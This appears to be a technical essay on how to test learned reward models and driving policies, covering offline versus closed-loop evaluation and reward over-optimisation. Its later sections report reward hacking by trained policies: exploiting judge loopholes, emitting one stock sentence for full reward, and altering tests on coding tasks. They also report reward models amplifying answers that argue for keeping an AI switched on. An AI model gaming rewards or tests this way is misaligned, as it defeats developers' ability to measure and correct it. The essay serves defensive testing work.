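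All these faults were mutants, but some of the worst integration faults involve no incorrect line of code. If one team's program outputs a score where higher means better and another team's program treats higher scores as worse, each program can be correct by its own specification. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a similar case. A study of mutants provides little evidence about which tests would catch such failures.

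### Steering errors and driving

Imitation learning allows a closer comparison because researchers can test the same network offline and online. In offline testing, the network sees images recorded while an expert was driving, and the tester measures how far its steering differs from the expert's. This works like a unit test because the network is frozen and its steering doesn't affect the next image. In online, or closed-loop, testing, the network drives, so its steering affects what it sees next. The component here is a policy rather than a reward function, but the question is still whether component test results predict failures in the whole system.

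Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. At several stages of training, they measured each network's error on recorded data and the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. They excluded the half with the higher error on recorded data, so the correlations below apply only to networks that did reasonably well on that measure.

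| Recorded data | Measure of error | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Front and side cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right | 0.65 |

(The signs are left out. More error went with fewer completed trips.)

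The usual method, in the first row, predicted driving success least well. A correlation of 0.39 means that offline error accounted for about 15% of the variation in driving success (0.39²), while a correlation of 0.77 accounts for about 59%. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, since a network that completes half its trips in the long run can easily complete 40% or 60% of them in a 25-trip test.

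Codevilla and colleagues also imitated a developer choosing between designs. In 12 sets of two to four networks, they checked whether the network with the lowest error also drove best. When they measured squared error, it did in six sets, compared with between four and five expected from choosing at random. When they measured how often the steering was off by more than 10% of the expert's angle, it did in ten sets.

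Two driving networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. An average easily hides such mistakes, because in two hours of recording at ten images a second, one second of terrible steering affects only 10 of 72,000 images.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined whether networks that pass an offline test also pass an online one. They ran each of three publicly available steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the offline test if its steering was off by less than 2.5° on average, and the online test if the car never strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane. The table below shows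 their results summed across the three networks.

| | Failed online | Passed online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed offline | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| Passed offline | 150 | 44 | 194 |
| Total | 224 | 46 | 270 |

Of the runs that failed the offline test, 97% also failed online. But 77% of the runs that passed it failed online too, compared with 83% of all runs. Runs that passed were therefore only slightly less likely to fail online than the average run, and the offline test missed two thirds of the online failures.

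These figures depend on the pass marks. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° by assuming a car at 30 km/h and a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and a 2.5° heading error moves it 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or about one metre, to the side. A stricter mark would have caught more failures but wouldn't have cleanly separated good runs from bad ones, because the rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for every network. The networks also drove poorly in this simulator, and the share of offline passes that fail in simulation should be lower for better networks.

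They then looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the offline result could replace the online one. No rule they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

The two runs that failed offline and passed online were just over the offline limit and took place on short roads. On a longer road, the car would have drifted too far. Short training runs can miss failures in the same way, because a policy may need more time to go wrong.

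### How small errors grow

In one of Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios, the steering error was below 1° on every recorded image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Small errors can add up like this if they are all in the same direction. A car travelling at 30 km/h with its heading always 1° too far right moves sideways by about 15 centimetres a second, or 1.5 metres in ten seconds. If the 1° error is randomly left or right each second, the car typically ends up within half a metre of where it should be. The average size of the error is 1° in both cases, so the offline test gives them the same score.

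The drift also changes the policy's input. In a recording, the expert has steered the car back to the middle of the lane before the next image, regardless of the network's output. When the network drives, its first error moves the car to a position the expert seldom visited. The network has had little training on images from there, so its next error is likely to be larger, which moves the car even further from the positions covered in training. Researchers call this compounding error.

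A simple model shows how fast the damage can grow. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each step on the expert's path, and never finds its way back afterwards. The chance that it is off the path at step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, so the expected number of steps off the path in an episode of T steps is

sum over t = 1 to T of [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≈ ε × T² / 2

The approximation holds when ε × T is small. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a policy spends about 5 steps of a 100-step episode off the path, and about 19 steps of a 200-step episode. Doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the number of steps off the path, but an offline test measures the same 0.1% error rate in both cases.

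Real policies often recover, so this is close to a worst case. Their recovery depends on whether they have learned what to do away from the path, which an offline test can check if its data include such situations. The side cameras point 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. The disturbances to the expert's steering provide examples of recovery. This is probably why both kinds of data raised the test's correlation with driving performance. Adding up the steering errors over several consecutive images of ordinary expert driving didn't help, which surprised Codevilla and colleagues.

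A policy trained with a learned reward function can also reach situations that the tests didn't cover, even though the reward function itself doesn't choose actions. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, the reward functions were trained mostly on skilled running and then had to score policies that were just starting to learn. Training can also push a policy toward unfamiliar situations that the reward function overrates, whereas a driving policy reaches them by accident. Errors are less likely to build up when a reward model only picks one of 16 replies, since the next choice may not depend on the last.

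### Scores on recorded data in 2026

Newer offline tests of driving ask whether a planned path is safe and gets somewhere, instead of only how far it is from the expert's path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight driving systems on one such test, NAVSIM, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. NAVSIM checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic. Each part of its score runs from 0 to 1:

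score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems for the older measure, distance from the expert's path, but the figures they print give about −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few systems. The system with the smallest distance from the expert's path was the second-worst driver.

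The correlation of 0.90 is high but uncertain, because with only eight systems the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. With so little data, many formulas also correlate equally well. Multiplying only the collision, road and progress parts also gives 0.90, as does adding the road and progress parts. If a team tries several formulas on the same eight systems and keeps the best, that formula will probably do worse on the next eight.

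Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, while avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. Collisions still matter, but all eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding them, so that part of the test barely distinguished between the systems. Likewise, a reward test that every candidate passes does little to help a developer rank them, even if it checks for the most serious fault.

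A system called SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that their version of Bench2Drive reports slow driving separately, so the drop may have another cause. They also suggest a "snowball effect", in which a car that is slightly slow for four seconds misses a green light, waits, falls behind and runs out of time. This is compounding error again, although they can't show from their data that it caused the differences.

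The eight systems differed in their cameras, network designs and training data. Wang and colleagues cite research in which Waymo, a self-driving car company, found that offline error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as systems of one design grew, but that this relationship did not hold across designs. An offline score may therefore be more reliable for comparing versions of one system than for comparing different systems.

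*DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports weaker correlations for vision-language models, which take in both images and text. It compares three levels of offline test with closed-loop driving. The rank correlation was 0.66 for recognising what is in the scene, 0.60 for putting the parts of the scene together, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. The simplest tests predicted driving best, so a test that looks more like the final task isn't necessarily a better predictor.

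*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why the two kinds of score disagree:

- The recordings cover the expert's situations and not the policy's own.
- An offline test often marks down a different but equally good choice.
- The other road users in a recording don't react.
- Closed-loop results depend on the vehicle's controls, the simulator and chance.

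The second reason also applies to reward tests that accept only one reference answer as correct. The survey recommends reporting at least one score from real recordings and one from a reactive simulation.

Codevilla, Ul Haq and Wang and their colleagues all measured driving in simulators, so their correlations don't cover real roads. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated scenarios with similar stretches of real recordings. For two of their networks, the average steering errors on simulated and real images were within 2.5° of each other in about 96% of the pairs, but for the third this was true of only 66%. Since 2.5° was also the pass mark, even a difference within that limit could turn a pass into a failure. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared virtual and physical testing directly in *Mind the Gap!*. They also published a replication and extension of earlier work on testing a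 driving model alone and as part of a full system. Researchers are still studying the difference between simulators and roads, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys their work.

### Dividing effort between the two levels

Ul Haq and colleagues' simulations took about half an hour each. At that rate, simulating the 76 runs that had failed offline took about 38 hours and changed two results, while simulating the 194 that had passed took about 97 hours and uncovered 150 failures. A developer with similar tests should repair a component as soon as it fails and save full simulations for candidates that pass.

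This assumes that a component failure warns of a system failure as reliably as it did in the steering study. A reward test with a doubtful oracle raises more false alarms, so someone should read the failed cases before changing the reward function.

Component tests become more informative when their inputs come from the situations the policy will reach. The correlation in Codevilla and colleagues' study nearly doubled when they changed only the recorded data. For a learned reward function, this means saving behaviour from policies trained on it, both early in training and after they become skilled. People then judge a sample, and the clear cases become new unit tests. This requires at least one training run, so a team can't finish all its component tests before it starts on the whole system.

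The first whole-system tests can be small. A short run with a small policy will exercise the code that assembles the reward model's input, combines the signals and applies the KL penalty, if the large run will use the same code. But a short run may end before compounding errors appear, as on the short roads, so some test runs need to be as long as the real ones.

The smallest test that reproduces a whole-system failure is worth writing because it makes the fault easier to find and is quick enough to run every time the code changes. If no unit test can reproduce the failure, the cause probably lies in how the components interact, and the team should keep a small whole-system test for it.

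Google's recommended mix of 80% unit tests and 20% broader ones is based on the number of tests, which is a poor guide to computing time when the broader tests involve training. A team with 1,000 one-second unit tests and 250 half-hour training runs has that mix, but its unit tests take about 17 minutes of computing time and its training runs take 125 hours. Cutting unit tests would save very little, so the more important decision is which candidates to test with training runs.

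## Testing the reward while an optimiser searches for its errors

Letting an optimiser choose the test inputs is a middle option between a fixed unit test and a full training run. A person writing a test set picks responses that look typical or tricky, while an optimiser picks those the reward model scores highest, including ones the model overrates.

### Why a fixed test set understates the risk

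Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one in 1,000 of the policy's responses. If a tester checks the scores of 300 responses drawn at random, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that none of them is overrated, so the reward model will probably pass. Best-of-N sampling is much more likely to find the error.

| N | Chance that the user gets an overrated response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
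| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Every row uses the same reward model, so its accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't change. Reinforcement learning can favour the overrated responses even more strongly. If they score half a point above all the others and β is 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies their odds by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, and they make up 96% of its output.

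A tester can use the same arithmetic by drawing 16 responses to each of 300 prompts and reading only the highest-scoring response to each. This takes no more reading than checking 300 random responses, but the 300 are selected from 4,800, so the chance of missing the error falls from 74% to 0.8%. The calculation assumes that the error is equally common on every prompt and that the reader recognises it.

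### What low average error guarantees

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) measure a policy's value as its average true reward minus the usual KL penalty. Regret is the value lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, calculated as the value of the best policy for the true reward minus that of the best policy for the learned reward.

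Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how wrong a learned reward can be about a trained policy:

average error on the policy's responses ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

C² = average over the training distribution of (probability under the policy / probability in training)²

The result requires that the training distribution can produce everything the policy writes, and that C is finite. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as an average over the training distribution, with each error multiplied by the ratio of the policy's probability to the training distribution's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the root mean square of the error times the root mean square of the ratio, both taken over the training distribution.

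In the example above, let the error be 1 on the overrated responses and 0 on all others. The root mean squared error is then only √0.001, or 0.032. A policy that writes only overrated responses has a C of √(0.001 × 1,000²), or 31.6. The limit on its error is therefore 0.032 × 31.6 = 1, which is also its actual error. To rule out this failure, a guarantee must limit both the average error and how far the policy moves from the training data.

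The policy trained on the learned reward scores at least as high on that reward as the truly best policy does. Its regret is therefore at most the error on its own responses plus the error on the best policy's responses. Because of the second error, a tester also has to look for excellent responses that the reward model underrates.

Dandapanthula and colleagues used a similar bound to choose which responses people should label when correcting a faulty judge, a language model that scores responses. Their method samples mainly from a policy already optimised against that judge, with extra weight on responses the policy rarely gives. In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256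 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on responses sampled by their method reduced it to 2.1%.

Each question in that experiment had only two possible answers, and the researchers calculated the optimised policy exactly. They then tried a more realistic task, where a model wrote clinical notes and a faulty judge rewarded invented vital signs. Each correction of the judge used only eight labelled notes. When the model was trained on the judge corrected with ordinary notes, 19.8% of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The rate was 1.0% when the labelled notes came from the researchers' method. Another language model stood in for the physicians, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the difference.

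### When a KL penalty helps

Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit this kind of damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that its success depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is independent of true quality and both are light-tailed, roughly meaning extreme values become exponentially rare, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the policy. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous learned reward with almost no KL penalty and be no better than it was at the start.

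For example, suppose the chance of an error of M points or more is 1/M². A policy could behave normally except in one reply out of every 100,000, which is overrated by a million points. Its average reward would rise by 10 points. The KL divergence, which the penalty multiplies by β, would be only about 0.00001 × log(0.00001/10⁻¹²), or 0.00016.

Kwa and colleagues tested the scores of two open reward models for heavy tails and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, and the best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would raise the KL divergence by about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03 points. They warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality and that future rewards may have heavier tails. Capping the score prevents the extreme case but would still allow an error of one point on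 one response in 1,000.

### Over-optimisation since 2022

Over-optimisation is the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimised against the smaller models, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

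true score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Going from N = 16 to N = 1,000 raises d only from 1.35 to 2.43, so a test that stops at 16 may end before the peak. The researchers chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000.

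In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning followed a different curve and used much more KL divergence for the same improvement. KL divergence therefore can't be used to compare how strongly two different optimisers have optimised against a reward model. Adding a KL penalty had an effect like stopping early. Reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons seemed about equally robust, but Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

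*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

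An imperfect reward doesn't have to produce this curve, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant error, which is harmless under best-of-N.

### Which error the policy finds first

A reward model may have dozens of errors, but a policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes writes a response that triggers the error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines the exposure of a worthless pattern, such as a lone bracket, as the rate at which the starting policy writes it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. A tester can measure both rates before training.

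They trained policies on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. In the 12 main runs where the policy began to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. In some later runs, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61%, but the policy wrote the second about four times as often and exploited it first. The other pattern sometimes became dominant later, so a tester who fixes only the first error may soon encounter the next.

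A policy that almost never writes any of the patterns may not find them. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled natural responses matched a pattern, so the researchers had to teach the patterns to the policy first. Three control runs without this teaching showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but longer or larger runs may still find rare patterns.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO rewards a response for scoring higher than the others in its group, and on a hard problem the worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts. A test with only easy prompts could therefore miss the fault.

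### Reward Under Attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models at three levels of pressure. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate at each step the chance that a solution will succeed. The third was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which looks for the first wrong step. A solution's reward was the score of its last step for the Skywork models and the lowest score of any step for the Qwen model.

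The first level applied fixed edits (the metamorphic tests described earlier) to the two larger models. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length usually moved the reward by less than 0.1. The models were much less consistent on edits that should lower the reward. When the researchers inserted an unfounded assumption, Qwen's reward fell by 0.78 on average and Skywork's by only 0.15. The results for pairing a solution with the wrong question are unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork detected the mismatch and Qwen mostly didn't, but the table of averages shows a larger fall for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

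At the second level, an optimiser with access to the reward model's internals searched for up to 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the reward of eight flawed solutions. At the third, the researchers used GRPO to train a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The only reward came from a process reward model, either the smaller Skywork model or Qwen.

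| Reward model | Reward of flawed solutions, before and after adding tokens | Reward after training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | Above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 → 0.352 | Not tried | Not tried |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 1.0 | 0% |

The tokens that inflated the smaller Skywork model's reward also raised it on eight new solutions, from 0.305 to 0.924. The search failed on Qwen, where even the best tokens it found scored lower than adding none. Yet training against Qwen had the worse outcome. Within 100 steps the policy was answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but only Qwen's reward is clearly that high.

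A tester could have predicted Qwen's failure from the way it combines its scores. The reward is the lowest score of any step, so adding a step can never raise it. Few responses will therefore score higher than a single harmless sentence with no mathematics. The token search missed this because it only added text to existing solutions, so it could not test responses that leave the solution out, which the policy was able to produce.

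The trained Skywork policy also shows that a reward model can pass a fixed test on ordinary text and fail it on optimised text. The policy's solutions to new problems earned an average reward of 0.641, up from 0.246 before training. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics lowered this to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Rephrasing had made little difference at the first level. Model size may explain part of this discrepancy, since the first level used the larger Skywork model and this test used the smaller one. But optimisation also tends to produce the wording that a reward model overrates.

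The conditions were harsh because the policy could solve almost none of the problems. Exploiting errors in the reward was therefore nearly the only way to raise it, as on Lyu and colleagues' hard prompts. A control run that rewarded only correct answers would show how much the policy could have learned without exploiting those errors.

### A bias that passes paired tests

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created a fault that paired tests of the reward model can't find. They trained a language model to give both good and poor answers to some prompts, but only the good answers kept mentioning "AI" for no reason. People and language models compared the answers and correctly preferred the good ones.

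A reward model trained on those comparisons learned to reward the word "AI" itself. The paired test catches this fault, since the model scored the answer with "AI" higher 77% of the time when two answers differed in little else. Under best-of-16 sampling, the share of responses containing the word rose from 20% to 60%, and under PPO it reached almost 100%.

The researchers then replaced that reward model with four others, trained elsewhere, that had done well on RewardBench. In the paired test, all four scored the answer without the word higher in 70% to 87% of pairs. Although they passed this test, best-of-N sampling still made the word more common as N grew.

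In the paired test, one of them, Skywork-Reward, scored answers with the word 4.5 points lower on average than answers without it. But among the responses the policy wrote, those with the word scored about 31 points higher, because they were much better in other ways. The penalty for the word was far too small to change the choice.

The effect is hard to attribute to either the reward model or the policy alone. The reward model correctly scored the better answer higher, and most of the policy's responses didn't contain the word before selection. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, best-of-N no longer amplified the word. A small difference in quality brought the effect back, raising the share of responses containing the word from 11% to 33%.

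The same thing happened with answers that promoted a brand or argued for keeping the AI switched on. The researchers created the link between bias and quality deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A tester can look for such a link by drawing 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts and comparing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with all the responses. Any brand, opinion or phrase that is much more common among the highest-scoring responses is worth investigating, whether or not the reward model scores it higher in a paired test.

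### Training an attacker and a detector

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a reward model's errors. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activity to learn to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses, while the Hacker learns to avoid detection. In later training, the policy gets less reward for responses that the Auditor classifies as likely exploits.

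A policy based on Llama 3.1 and trained with ordinary PPO cheated on 56.9% of coding tasks, for example by altering the tests. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits lowered this to 32.3%, and using the Auditor lowered it to 18.4%. Both rates were still well above the 3.8% measured before any reinforcement learning. The method requires access to the reward model's internals and may miss faults that come from the human data. The Auditor also becomes part of the reward, so it needs to be tested too.

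### A graded procedure

The tests below are in order of cost. The figures are for guidance and will vary with the size of the models.

| Stage | Typical cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed edits | Minutes of computing and a few hours of reading | Faults somebody has already thought of |
| 2. Best-of-N | 25,600 responses for 100 prompts at N = 256, and a few hundred to read | Overrated responses the policy already writes, and habits that selection amplifies |
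| 3. Adversarial search | About ten GPU-hours, and access to the model's weights | Overrated text the policy would almost never write |
| 4. Short training runs | Tens of GPU-hours per run with a small policy | Faults the policy reaches step by step, and faults in how the components interact |

**Fixed edits** come first because a failure on them is easy to understand and repair. The tester should stop and fix any failure that a reader confirms. Passing is only weak evidence that the reward function will score optimised text correctly, so there is no point in adding hundreds of similar edits before moving on.

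In a best-of-N test with 100 prompts and 256 responses to each, the 100 winners are the responses the reward model scores highest for each prompt. An error that affects one response in 10,000 and always gets the top score has a 92% chance of appearing among the winners, compared with 1% in a random sample of 100 responses. The tester should also pick winners from smaller groups of the same responses, such as the first 16, and have someone who can't see the scores compare them with the winners from all 256. If that person prefers the smaller group's winner for at least 61 of the 100 prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.035) and the reward model needs repair. If the product will use best-of-16 with the same policy and similar prompts, the tester can reasonably stop after a clean result at 256.

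This is also the time to measure exposure to each known fault. Lyu and colleagues did so with 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs.

Kwa and colleagues' adversarial search took eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. The tester should fix the time limit in advance, since a search can always run longer. The search should be allowed to delete and replace text, because a search that only added tokens missed the fault in Qwen. High-scoring nonsense text matters most if the policy might produce it or if users can supply it. The tester should still run the next stage if the search finds nothing.

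In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 short training runs of small language models on coding tasks, using about 9,000 hours on A100 chips, or 28 hours per run. They recorded the training step at which the model cheated in half of its responses. That step varied between runs with the same settings, and models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach it, so one test run is not enough. Sampling more responses per prompt also made the cheating happen earlier, so a test run should use the settings planned for the real one.

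During each run, the tester needs a judge other than the reward model to assess a sample of responses at regular intervals. The tester should stop the run if the learned reward keeps rising while the judged quality falls. Otherwise, the run should continue to a length fixed in advance. That length limits what the tester can rule out if no problem appears. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards from a pattern before clearly exploiting it. At the slow end of their results, a 100-step run would reveal only patterns that earned about seven or more rewards per step at the start.

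Small runs can help predict failures in larger ones. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when a model with 4 billion would start cheating under eight different training plans. The predicted median step was off by 11% on average, while an estimate from five real runs of the larger model was off by 24%. However, they already had a detector for each kind of cheating, so the method can't predict a fault that nobody has noticed.

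Errors found in later stages should become fixed tests in stage 1. After a repair, the tester has to start again from stage 1. The tester should also hold back some prompts for the final check, because a reward model repaired five times against the same 100 prompts may have learned little beyond those prompts.

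## Checking test scores against trained policies

Short training runs can find faults in a single reward model. Testers who do them for many reward models can also compare each model's score on quicker tests with the policy it trained, to see whether those tests predict anything. Few teams do this, since every reward model needs its own run. In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), for example, a robotics team compared reward models on recorded behaviour because training a policy for every variant was impractical. Researchers have published several comparisons of test scores with trained policies for language models, and the results depend heavily on the optimiser.

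### The same reward models under two optimisers

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models and seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. A fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote the 16 responses. The researchers also tried stronger models, but these got so many responses right that the reward model's choice mattered less. A team whose policy already does well on its tasks should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87.

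They also used PPO to train the same Tulu model on 17 of the reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same family, poor scores | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
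| Same family, but trained on different prompts from those used in PPO | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

(The last two columns average different tasks, so only figures within a column are comparable.)

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. When used for PPO, the top-scoring one raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between reward model and policy, and the gap remained when they tried a smaller KL penalty. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, but they didn't test whether this causes the poor PPO results.

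Benchmark score and PPO result correlate at about −0.72 across the 14 reward models left after excluding the three poor ones. A developer who picked the highest scorer would have got the worst policy of the 14. The highest scorers were also the mismatched models, so the high scores themselves did not cause the harm.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy scores are "a prerequisite for strong training with RLHF, but they are not sufficient" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They advise developers to retrain a high-scoring reward model in their own setup using its recipe, rather than download the finished model. "Prerequisite" is roughly right for the very lowest scores, since training with the reward model that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's score to 38.0. But a reward model that scored 41.4 produced a policy that scored 56.4, the same as the policy from a Llama-based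 reward model that scored 69.5.

### Nine reward models in a narrow range

Mismatch can't explain the results for the nine strong reward models from the policy's own family. Among these, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at about −0.26, so policies trained with the better-scoring reward models tended to be slightly worse. But the 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation, or a moderately useful positive one.

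A narrow range of scores makes any relation hard to see. The nine policies differed by only 1.2 points, which could be mostly luck in training. If we add the three poor reward models from the same family, the correlation rises to 0.88, and it stays at 0.88 without the worst of the three.

A standard formula gives the correlation to expect in a narrower group if the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere:

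r_narrow = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the wide group and u is the narrow group's standard deviation divided by the wide group's. The benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 among the nine and 19.2 among the twelve, so u is 0.31 and the expected correlation is about 0.50, right at the top of the interval. Perhaps a higher score stops helping somewhere above 50, as Malik and colleagues believe, but nine reward models are too few to tell. A study needs about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level.

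The way Malik and colleagues reported their PPO results may also have made them look more similar than they were. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, across various settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that improved and stayed good.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each one in turn played the true reward while the other nine played learned rewards, which gives 90 pairs but still only ten models. For each pair they measured accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

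(true score after training on the learned reward − starting score) / (true score after training on the true reward − starting score)

Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 under best-of-N and at 0.64 under PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, because reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

They compared their results with a simple model in which the learned score is the true score plus independent random error, both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned reward then contains, on average,

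d = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

points of true reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the true score and τ that of the error. The accuracy works out as 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π. At 60% accuracy, only about 0.1 of each extra point is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is 0.9.

If a reward model's errors were just random noise, a tester would need to measure only its accuracy, and more optimisation would never lower the true score. This was nearly the case under best-of-N when the true reward was a model trained on unflipped labels. When the true reward was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the true score eventually fell for almost every learned reward, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors evidently weren't just random noise, and some were probably concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, which optimisation favours.

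The pairs a tester should write depend on how the policy is optimized. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the outcome. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of an excellent and a middling response was a better predictor, probably because PPO moves the policy further up the quality scale. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped a little, raising the rank correlation under PPO from 0.64 to at most 0.69. With a fixed labelling budget, though, the extra responses gave no significant advantage under PPO.

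### Scores that are right but too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. Suppose a policy writes two responses to a question equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models are perfectly accurate because they rank the better response higher. Reinforcement learning pushes each response up or down by roughly its probability times its score minus the average score. For the better response, that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the first model and 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.5) = 0.005 with the second, so the policy learns 50 times more slowly from the second.

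Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores among a policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse of the variance's cube root. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound on that time is ten times higher.

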